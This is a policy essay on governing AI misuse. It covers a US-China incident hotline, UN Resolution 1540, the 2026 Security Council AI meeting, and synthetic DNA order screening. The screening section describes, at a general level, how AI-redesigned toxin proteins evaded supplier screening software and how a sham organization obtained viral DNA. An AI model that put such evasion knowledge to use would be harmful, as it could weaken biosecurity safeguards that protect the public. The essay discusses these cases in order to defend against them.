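### A hotline and a forged attack

Chan wants a hotline partly for attacks that a group disguises as the other country's work. Suppose a ransomware gang in a third country shuts down the computers that settle payments between several large American banks. The gang sends its commands through hijacked machines at a Chinese university and uses a Chinese open-weight model. Its code contains notes in Chinese and resembles a program that Chinese state hackers once used.

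These clues are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose American investigators expect the Chinese state to be behind 30 of every 100 attacks this serious. Suppose also that the clues would turn up in 27 of those 30 attacks, and in 14 of the other 70 because many criminals use Chinese models and hijacked Chinese computers. The chance that the Chinese state is responsible for an attack with these clues is then 27 in 41, or 66%. If AI made forgery so easy that 35 of the other 70 attacks showed the same clues, the chance would fall to 27 in 62, or 44%. In both cases, a government that retaliated at once would run a serious risk of hitting the wrong country.

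A hotline gives it a way to ask first. In this example the exchange takes about a day.

| Step | Hours after discovery | What happens | What both governments must have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 to 4 | Banks report the failure, and investigators find the clues | Which attacks justify a message |
| Message | 5 | The American duty officer sends the addresses of the hijacked machines and the times of the commands | Named contacts on duty day and night, a standard form and a language |
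| Acknowledgment | 6 | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt | A limit of one hour |
| Reply | 18 | China sends records from the university's machines | A deadline, and the power to get records quickly |
| Decision | 24 | The United States delays retaliation, and both ask the third country to arrest the gang | Who speaks for each government, and what each tells the public |

The governments could agree to send a message whenever they are considering retaliation for an attack. This threshold is easier to apply than one based on money lost or people affected, which nobody knows in the first hours. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreeing on contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks they can do this without trusting each other, as long as they accept that both countries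 are vulnerable.

A bare denial from China would change little, since China would deny the attack whether or not it was guilty. Records showing that the commands reached the university from the third country would be better evidence. If China could supply such records in 80% of the cases where it was innocent, and could forge convincing ones in 20% of the cases where it was guilty, supplying them would lower the chance that it was responsible from 66% to about 33%. That is far from proof of innocence, but it is a good reason to wait for more evidence.

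The hotline would do little to stop the attack, because AI-assisted intrusions can be so fast that the damage might be complete before the first message went out. China would also learn from the message which machines the Americans had traced and how quickly. The Americans could reveal less by sending addresses and times without explaining how they got them.

The planned incident channel may not cover such a message. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But in the example, the attacked country needs to ask a question, and China and the model's developer may not know that anything has happened. The two governments would have to agree to use the channel for questions as well as warnings.

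### When nobody answers

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward. A direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton for about a week. China's defense minister also declined a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

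In both cases the Chinese side chose not to talk, so better equipment would not have helped. Taking a call from the country that has just bombed your embassy can look weak, and a leader may want to know what happened before saying anything. An AI hotline should therefore connect duty officers, who can confirm that they received a message without speaking for their president. If the messages were written, the officers would also not have to improvise an answer. The United States and Russia already have centers that work this way. They set them up in the 1980s to reduce the risk of nuclear war and agreed in 2013 to use them for serious cyber incidents too.

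Unlike most of what Chan proposes, a hotline is easy to check. Each side can send test messages at random hours and time the replies. But tests can't show whether the officer will be allowed to answer in a real crisis, or stop a guilty government from using the line to buy time. The attacked country should therefore limit how long it promises to wait. It could promise to wait for the agreed reply time, for instance 12 hours, unless the attack is still going on.

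### Could the proposals work while the countries are rivals?

Qi thinks cooperation is feasible under three conditions. It should deal with specific problems, such as AI-assisted hacking of hospitals, and avoid ideology. It should proceed in small, separate steps, so that officials can build trust by working together. And its measures against misuse should not hold back lawful uses of AI or widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

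The hotline easily meets all of these conditions. Limits on help with biological weapons probably do too, since few honest customers need that help. But Qi's third condition would make it hard to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, which many people in poorer countries use because they are free. He wants to avoid "broad limitations on capability diffusion". Critics of open release would answer that poorer countries also have the weakest defenses against criminals who use the same models. A limit covering only models that could help novices make dangerous viruses might satisfy both Qi and these critics.

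O'Hanlon finds Chan's recommendations sensible but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against one another. He notes that efforts to create a system for verifying compliance with the treaty against biological weapons have not succeeded, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a settlement that both can accept.

His doubt applies most to shared threat information, which officials would probably cut off first in a serious dispute. Common safeguards might last longer, because each country has its own reasons to keep its models from helping terrorists. Even when the two countries are on good terms, neither government could reach the gang in the example, so Zheng considers cooperation between two countries necessary but insufficient.

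Rivals need a hotline more than friends do, and the Soviet Union and the United States kept one through the worst years of the Cold War. A crisis over Taiwan would be the hardest test of a hotline between the United States and China, because American officials would be most likely to believe an attack on their banks that was forged to look Chinese just when Beijing was most likely to stop taking calls. After the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022, China canceled several military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation on crime and drugs. The two governments would need to agree in advance that the duty officers will keep answering the hotline, whatever else either side suspends.

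## Security Council Resolution 1540: obliging every state to control non-state actors

An agreement between the United States and China cannot oblige a third country to arrest an attacker who lives there. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had a similar limit, because they dealt mainly with governments and bound only those that had joined. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* orders all states, whether or not they have joined the treaties, to outlaw such weapons in private hands and to control the materials that go into them. It is the nearest precedent for a worldwide duty to prevent the misuse of AI, and part of it already applies to such misuse.

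### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for his country's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he also sold the technology abroad through a network of businessmen and suppliers in several countries. The network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also got a bomb design. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, and the network had arranged the sale through Dubai. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

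The Khan case shows private sellers doing business where the law was weakest, although his known customers were governments, not terrorists. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports, and the factory's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Criminals who pick the AI model with the fewest safeguards exploit the same kind of gap.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments also feared that such a network might sell to terrorists. President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution in September 2003, and the Council adopted one unanimously on April 28, 2004. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how negotiators narrowed the text to a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. For example, the sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting shipments after China objected.

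### What the text requires

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it issue binding orders in response to a threat to peace. Every country accepts this power when it joins the UN, so it must comply even with resolutions it opposes. However, states are bound only by what the Council "decides" in the text, and anything it "calls upon" them to do is a request.

Chatham House, a London research institute, identifies three major obligations in the resolution. States must not support non-state actors who try to get these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using them, and those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. They must also control what the resolution calls related materials, by counting and guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

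The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Neither motive nor group membership matters, so states don't have to agree on who is a terrorist. The definition also covers government employees who act without that authority. Khan ran a state laboratory, but if he had no lawful authority to sell centrifuges, he was a non-state actor when he sold them. A government virologist who used an AI model for a private weapons project would also be one.

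States report on their measures to the 1540 Committee, which is made up of all 15 Council members. The committee can ask states questions, publish their reports and pass on requests for help, but it cannot punish anyone. Only the Council could impose sanctions on a state that ignored its duties, and any of the five permanent members could veto them.

### Twenty years of results

By the committee's latest comprehensive review, in 2022, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report. These reports don't show whether controls are enforced, because a state can report a law that its police have never used, and the committee has no inspectors to find out. The chair of the 1540 Committee said after the review that full implementation "remains a long-term task."

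Some states did change their laws, including states where Khan's network had operated. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. The resolution was probably only part of the reason. The United States had pressed Malaysia for years, and its parliament passed the law days before the prime minister went to Washington for a nuclear security summit.

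The committee's reviews have found that states do less to count and secure biological materials than nuclear or chemical ones. This is a problem for using the resolution against AI misuse, since it would matter most in biology. Part of the reason is that international inspectors already visit nuclear sites and chemical plants, whereas the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectorate. Dangerous germs also grow, so the number of vials in a freezer is a poor measure of how much material a thief could produce from one of them.

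It is harder to say whether the resolution has prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many people would have attempted them without it. It did not stop the Islamic State from making and using mustard gas in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s. The resolution bound both countries, but their governments could not enforce laws against chemical weapons in cities they had lost.

### Legislation without consent

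*UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says the resolution "was not easily adopted." In an open debate six days before the vote, several countries objected to the way the Council was imposing obligations. States normally take on legal duties by signing treaties, but here 15 governments were telling all the others which laws to pass, with no end date and no particular crisis behind the demand. India warned that the Council was taking over the work of a legislature. Pakistan, then a Council member, argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes should not oversee non-proliferation, but still voted for the resolution.

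Supporters replied that a treaty would take years and that the countries most useful to a smuggler might never join. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures under each state's own procedures, but leaves each state to decide the wording of its laws and the length of prison sentences.

The objection is right about legitimacy, and it also matters for compliance. A government that sees a duty as somebody else's priority will tend to do the minimum, and a committee that can't punish will have trouble getting more. The objection would be even stronger for AI, because the United States and China both hold vetoes and their companies build most of the leading models. The two governments could write duties for everyone else and block any that would burden their own developers.

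### Testing the clauses on AI

The resolution does not mention AI, but most of its duties apply regardless of the tools an attacker uses. Someone who tries to make a nerve agent breaks the law that the resolution requires states to adopt, whether the instructions came from a textbook or a chatbot.

| Duty | What it already covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No state support (paragraph 1) | A government that gives a group a model to help it make a nerve agent | A government that lets a developer publish a model for general use |
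| Criminal laws (paragraph 2) | Making a biological weapon with AI help, attempting to, or assisting | Ransomware, fraud, attacks on power grids |
| Counting and guarding (paragraph 3a and b) | Germs, chemicals and equipment on control lists | Model weights, unless a state lists them |
| Borders and exports (paragraph 3c and d) | Smuggled laboratory equipment | Downloads of open-weight models, foreigners' use of closed ones |
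| Reports (paragraph 4) | Laws and controls on these weapons | Tests of models, AI incidents |

Suppose a man in one country downloads an open-weight model published by a company in a second country. He runs it on a rented machine in a third country and orders equipment from a fourth to grow a dangerous virus. Resolution 1540 requires his own government to have a law against what he is doing, and requires the fourth country to regulate the export if the equipment is on its control list. It does not require the developer's country to have the model tested before release, or the country that hosts the machine to make the hosting company check who its customers are, although those are the two places where someone could have restricted the model.

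The duty to forbid assistance doesn't fill this gap, because an accomplice normally has to know about the crime. Most legal systems would treat a dealer as an accomplice if he sold a model with its refusals removed to a customer he knew was growing anthrax. They would not treat a developer that way for publishing a model that millions of strangers use.

States could partly close the gap without a new resolution. The resolution's "related materials" include technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, as long as a treaty, an arrangement between exporting countries or a national control list covers it. A government that put certain model weights on its list could then argue that it had a duty to guard them and control their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration listed the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones, and in May the Trump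 administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The main arrangement for biology, the Australia Group, does not include China, and it exempts information already in the public domain, which would probably include any freely downloadable model. Control lists therefore help mostly against the theft of closed models and do little about published ones.

Hacking is outside the resolution, however much damage it does. Most of the known criminal misuse of AI in 2025 and 2026 was hacking or fraud, so even full implementation of the resolution would not have affected it. Cybercrime treaties require members to make hacking a crime, but they bind only the countries that join, which is the problem the Council set out to avoid in 2004.

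According to the United Nations (2022), the committee must hold its next comprehensive review before December 2027. It could use the review to ask states whether their laws on attempts and assistance cover help from an AI system, and whether they have told AI developers about those laws. The resolution already calls on states to inform industry of its legal obligations. Asking these questions would not require a vote on a new resolution, but the committee works by consensus, so one unwilling member could prevent it.

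### Why nuclear controls don't transfer whole

In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng gives three reasons why nuclear non-proliferation has worked against non-state actors. Strict controls on materials and technology made a bomb very hard to get. Export controls and treaties made each government responsible for the companies, institutions and people within its borders. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists with few places to operate.

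AI lacks the first of these. International inspectors can detect missing plutonium by measuring stocks, and they treat about 8 kilograms as the amount that could make a bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to measure. Zheng adds that models, data and computing power are spread across ordinary businesses, often beyond effective government oversight, so limits on quantity won't work as they do for nuclear material.

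Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Few companies can make them, and a data center with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide. Controls on chips can therefore slow the training of new frontier models, but they do much less to stop an attacker who rents a few machines for a week to run an existing model.

Zheng may slightly overstate the effect of the controls. Enriching uranium is very difficult even where no law forbids it, and Khan's network evaded export controls for more than a decade. This makes the comparison worse for AI, because neither physical difficulty nor controls prevent its misuse.

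Duties on states could transfer to AI more easily, since a government can regulate a developer or a hosting company as it regulates a chemical plant. But such duties worked for nuclear material partly because inspectors can measure plutonium, which makes a law against careless handling enforceable. To enforce a law against careless release of a model, officials would need a test they can run and a score they agree is too high, and neither exists internationally.

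States share a norm against biological and chemical weapons but not against hacking, which many governments do themselves. Zheng therefore advises against "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and wants states to focus on the most catastrophic uses. The essay proposes that China and the United States first agree on red lines, then promote them through the UN, where members could clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse. This would be a narrow version of Resolution 1540 for AI, and it would still depend on physical checks where possible, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

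### The Council takes up frontier AI

On September 23, 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France, which held the presidency that month, justified the Council's involvement by the risk of misuse, since AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to more people. The Council used similar reasoning in 2004, when it found that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace and could therefore issue orders under Chapter VII. Nobody proposed such orders at the 2026 meeting, which was a briefing where company executives, scientists and governments set out their views.

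Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that misuse and loss of control were serious enough to concern the Security Council, not only economic or technology ministries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. He proposed that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system for serious incidents (Roytburg, 2026, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also includes common standards for testing models in the last step.

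The first step would change little if it only repeated that people may not make biological weapons with AI. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make these weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw their manufacture by non-state actors. The step would add something if it also required governments to make developers test whether a model can help make such weapons before releasing it. But that version would lose the support of some countries, possibly including the two that matter most.

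Verification would be harder. The biological weapons treaty still has no verification system, and examining a closed model requires its developer's cooperation. The alert system comes last in Amodei's plan but looks like the easiest part to start. A government can warn others of an incident without letting anyone inspect its companies, and the United States and China have already agreed in principle to warn each other.

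Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new weaknesses and threats. Including the operators is sensible, since a power company may notice an attack before any government does. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an incident. Without one, countries could report to a global system by very different standards, with some including every strange chatbot answer and others only events as serious as a blackout.

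Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, agreed that AI was intensifying cyberattacks by states and non-state actors. But he warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology," which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he also said that a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held back the rest.

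Roytburg notes that a few rich companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, could most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman making some concession to this complaint, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone."

The Security Council tried to address the same worry in the preamble to Resolution 1540, which states that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation in technology, and that peaceful aims should not serve as a cover for proliferation. Officials can sometimes follow both principles with nuclear technology, for example by selling a country reactor fuel but not the equipment to enrich uranium. The peaceful uses of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to separate from the dangerous ones, although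 its developer could leave out some knowledge of dangerous biology.

### American refusal and a Chinese-led organization

The United States does not want an international body to govern AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in 2025 that the country rejected all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." The day before the 2026 meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

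A resolution modeled on 1540 would answer part of this objection, because it would leave lawmaking and enforcement to each state. Russia's representative argued for something similar in September, saying that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. But the American government would still have to accept a binding duty to regulate its own developers. So far it has preferred voluntary promises, and it could veto any text that went further.

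China takes nearly the opposite position on institutions. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and called for firm action against its misuse by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal gangs. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he also encouraged open-source development and criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology. A duty to stop terrorists from misusing AI would fit these views as long as it left Chinese companies free to publish their models.

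In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 countries. The founding members include Pakistan but no major Western democracy. Fu described it as the first intergovernmental organization for AI and invited more countries to join. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

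The organization could help counter misuse by teaching members to defend their networks or assisting their police in investigating AI-assisted crime. It is less likely to restrict open-weight models, since access to them is a large part of what it offers. Because the United States is not a member, it also can't set rules that bind all the leading developers. Members could still carry out duties from the Security Council, so the two approaches are compatible in principle. But the partners of the United States and those of China might each develop their own tests and definitions, and an incident that one group considers serious might go unreported in the other.

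### Hosts, havens and victims

A worldwide resolution would be excessive if its only aim were to make developers test their models, because developers in a handful of countries build nearly all the capable ones. Other governments matter once a model has been released.

Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where A. Q. Khan's network made and traded centrifuge parts, now have large data centers. Their governments can require companies that rent out computers for open-weight models to check customers' identities, keep records and answer foreign police quickly. The strongest argument for a duty on all states is that if only some imposed these rules, attackers would rent computers in the others, much as Khan's partners chose where to manufacture.

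Other countries shelter the attackers. A duty to prosecute could help where a government has the means to prosecute but has never passed the necessary law. It would help less with Russia, which has long tolerated many ransomware gangs that attack foreigners and could veto any Security Council penalty for doing so. Nor would a new national law shut down the compounds in parts of Myanmar where workers, many of them captive, defraud people online, because armed groups protect the compounds. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people were being held there.

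Many governments are mainly victims of attacks by non-state actors. In 2022 a ransomware gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Qi Haotian points out that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and disinformation, while their regulators and police have less capacity to respond. A small group can cause disproportionate disruption there, and the effects can cross borders.

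These governments also want a say in the rules. "Developing countries cannot be reduced to the role of mere users," the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). She objected to receiving standards that her country had too little part in writing, and governments made the same complaint about Resolution 1540 in 2004. Consulting such countries early would take longer, but their officials would have to enforce the rules.

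They would also need money and staff. Resolution 1540 only invites richer states to help those that ask, and it created no fund. For AI, the same arrangement would leave a poor country with a legal duty to supervise data centers and trace intruders but nobody trained to do it. After the attack on Costa Rica, the United States gave the country $25 million to strengthen its cyber defenses. The United States and China could each offer such aid without the other's agreement, including to countries that both are trying to win over.

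## Screening DNA orders: a control that does not depend on the model

An AI model can explain how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, but it can't make the DNA. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies by uploading the sequence they want. These companies can therefore stop a dangerous order without knowing how the customer planned it. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that Chan's proposals will be enough, but he too lists screening the people who seek DNA synthesis tools among the promising ideas.

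### What a supplier checks

Software compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier reviews any order that closely matches one. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the supplier also considers who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A university laboratory with a vaccine project and a safety officer the supplier can reach by phone would probably get its DNA. The supplier should refuse an order from a new company that has no website and gives an apartment as its delivery address, and could report the company to the police.

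The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers DNA orders the best place to intervene because they reveal who the customer is and what DNA they want. Screening works the same way whether the customer consulted Claude, a downloaded model with its refusals removed or a textbook.

False alarms are the main everyday problem with screening, because many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that when one group tested BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, an average of 34% of its results wrongly indicated a link to a pathogen or toxin. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told Science News, in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, that "close to zero" people have actually tried to produce malicious proteins.

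In a made-up example, a supplier receives a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Employees then have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find the malicious one. An employee who has cleared thousands of harmless orders in a row may well clear the malicious one too, so better software has to raise fewer false alarms as well as catch more threats.

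### Where screening fails

Many suppliers may not screen at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably well above one in ten, because most large companies screen and other suppliers may do so without announcing it.

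Suppliers that screen also make mistakes. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, a fictitious organization with no laboratory ordered genetic material from a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening. Part of the problem is that a supplier normally sees only its own orders. Researchers are in the early stages of developing software that takes a customer's other purchases into account.

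Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA, with no supplier to review the order. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but many older ones are already in use.

Some attackers don't need synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Someone could also steal a germ from a laboratory, and chemical weapons involve no DNA. A customer check also wouldn't stop a scientist with a respectable job and a plausible reason for the order.

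### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening doesn't depend on a chatbot's safeguards, but another kind of AI could weaken it. Many toxins are proteins, which are chains of amino acids whose sequence DNA specifies. AI design tools can change much of a chain in ways meant to preserve the protein's shape, and perhaps its effect. Software that flags DNA orders for their resemblance to known toxins may then miss the altered version.

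*The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, October 2025) measured this risk. The researchers used freely available design software to generate roughly 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. They then checked whether the screening programs that DNA suppliers use would flag the corresponding DNA. The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. For some proteins, redesigned versions consistently got past at least one program.

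The team worked with four suppliers to patch the screening software, concentrating on the sequences most likely to keep their harmful function. The patched programs flagged about 97% of those sequences.

The team did the whole study on computers, so nobody knows whether the missed versions would have been toxic. An attacker would have to make and test them to find out. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and goes undetected by the patched software.

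A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), reports a harder test in which the four programs were given only pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The team included people from companies that sell DNA or screening software, who have an interest in showing that screening works, but it still expects programs that look for resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve. Programs that predict what a sequence does would be better, but none is ready for use.

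The way the team handled its findings may also be useful elsewhere. Two of its members had described the problem in a technical report dated October 2023, and suppliers had patches in place by the time the Science paper appeared two years later. This gave defenders a head start, as Anthropic's early access program for Claude Mythos did, though in this case only a few companies had to install the fix. The most sensitive data from the follow-up is not published, and researchers have to request access to it through a biosecurity organization in Geneva.

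### Rules in late 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy called NSTM-6. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, whereas the old framework largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified program has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

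A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. In a Science report relayed by 王, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he also said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

The policy's biggest gap is that it requires screening only for orders from federal grant holders, which leaves out terrorists. It can still stop them if suppliers that must screen those orders choose to screen all orders. The text "encourages" this but doesn't require it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Private money also funds legitimate work with dangerous germs. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that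 about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

Only Congress can fully close this gap. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. The House has its own bill. Neither has passed, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

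Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. All of them have their own interests in the matter. AI developers would bear little of the cost of screening DNA, and manufacturers that already screen would like their competitors to have the same expense. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that requirements could favor large suppliers, which can more easily afford to comply.

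| Place | Rule | Who would have to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills | In the Senate bill, all suppliers to American customers | Not passed |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |
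| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| China | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily | – |

The European proposal would be the strictest of these if it passes unchanged. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Britain's guidance covers much the same practices as the American rules, including those for benchtop machines, but has no penalties.

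China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents, and forbids individuals from buying them. These rules partly serve as a check on customers, but they don't require suppliers to compare ordered sequences with those of dangerous organisms. Mehta and Hopkins call China the largest market without national guidance on screening. However, two of its big suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

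### Fewer companies to bring in

An attacker can look for a supplier in a country with weak rules, as a criminal can look for an AI model with weak safeguards. Zakaria and colleagues note that suppliers that don't screen can also attract honest customers by offering lower prices and faster delivery. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to missing rules and cost, since few suppliers or governments actively oppose screening.

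Still, this weakest-link problem looks easier to solve than the one with AI models. Regulators can manage several hundred suppliers, and DNA is a physical product that the supplier has to ship each time. If a country adopts screening in 2028, its suppliers can check every order from then on, whereas a limit on open-weight models would not remove the copies people already had.

A country with a large market can also get foreign suppliers to follow its rules. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that requiring everyone who sells to American buyers to screen orders could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. That estimate assumes a law like the Senate bill. NSTM-6 gives foreign suppliers the same incentive only for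 sales to federally funded customers, and a supplier that sells only in its own region can ignore both.

Rivalry between the United States and China has hurt cooperation on DNA screening less than it has hurt the AI talks. BGI adopted the same industry standards as its American competitors without any agreement between the two governments. But mistrust discourages the two sides from sharing information about suspicious customers. Nearly all the companies that sell screening as a service are also American, and a Chinese supplier might not want to depend on them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science offers a free alternative, which it hosts in Switzerland to avoid association with any one national system.

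Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). With 700 suppliers, 80% coverage would still leave up to 140 that don't screen fully, so the plan also calls for keeping attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That goal conflicts somewhat with American policy. The government will publish a list of approved suppliers so that grant holders know where they may buy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers missing from the list may still screen, but the list would narrow an attacker's search for one that doesn't.

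### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

DNA screening combines non-proliferation and resilience, two approaches to AI misuse that their advocates often present as rivals. It is a form of non-proliferation because it keeps dangerous material away from people who might misuse it. It also fits the resilience approach, which starts by accepting that those people may already have a capable AI model.

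Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put non-proliferation first in *Superintelligence Strategy*, including controls on chips, model weights and public models. Their case is strongest where attackers have a lasting advantage over defenders. A pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a vaccine, and operators of power grids and water systems may take years to repair known weaknesses.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that controls on AI models weaken every year while becoming more intrusive. The first model with a new ability is very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it would be about $400,000, which a small company could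 afford. To prevent such training, a government would have to supervise far more organizations and ordinary computers than it does now.

Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer," to prepare for its arrival. Frontier developers show everyone what is coming, and governments and companies then have a limited period to repair software, screen DNA orders or train hospital staff. Governments would have to do much less than if they tried to stop the spread forever. Project Glasswing was an attempt to prepare for hacking capabilities in this way.

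However, the history of American DNA screening suggests that governments may not prepare in time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new screening policy within 90 days. It came out 15 months after that deadline and will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after his order. By contrast, the best open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the closed ones. Screening is relatively cheap, both parties and much of the industry support it, and the government published its first guidance on it in 2010. Defenses that cost more or have determined opponents will probably take longer. Toner's approach can still work, but governments would have to begin preparing for some capabilities before any model has them.

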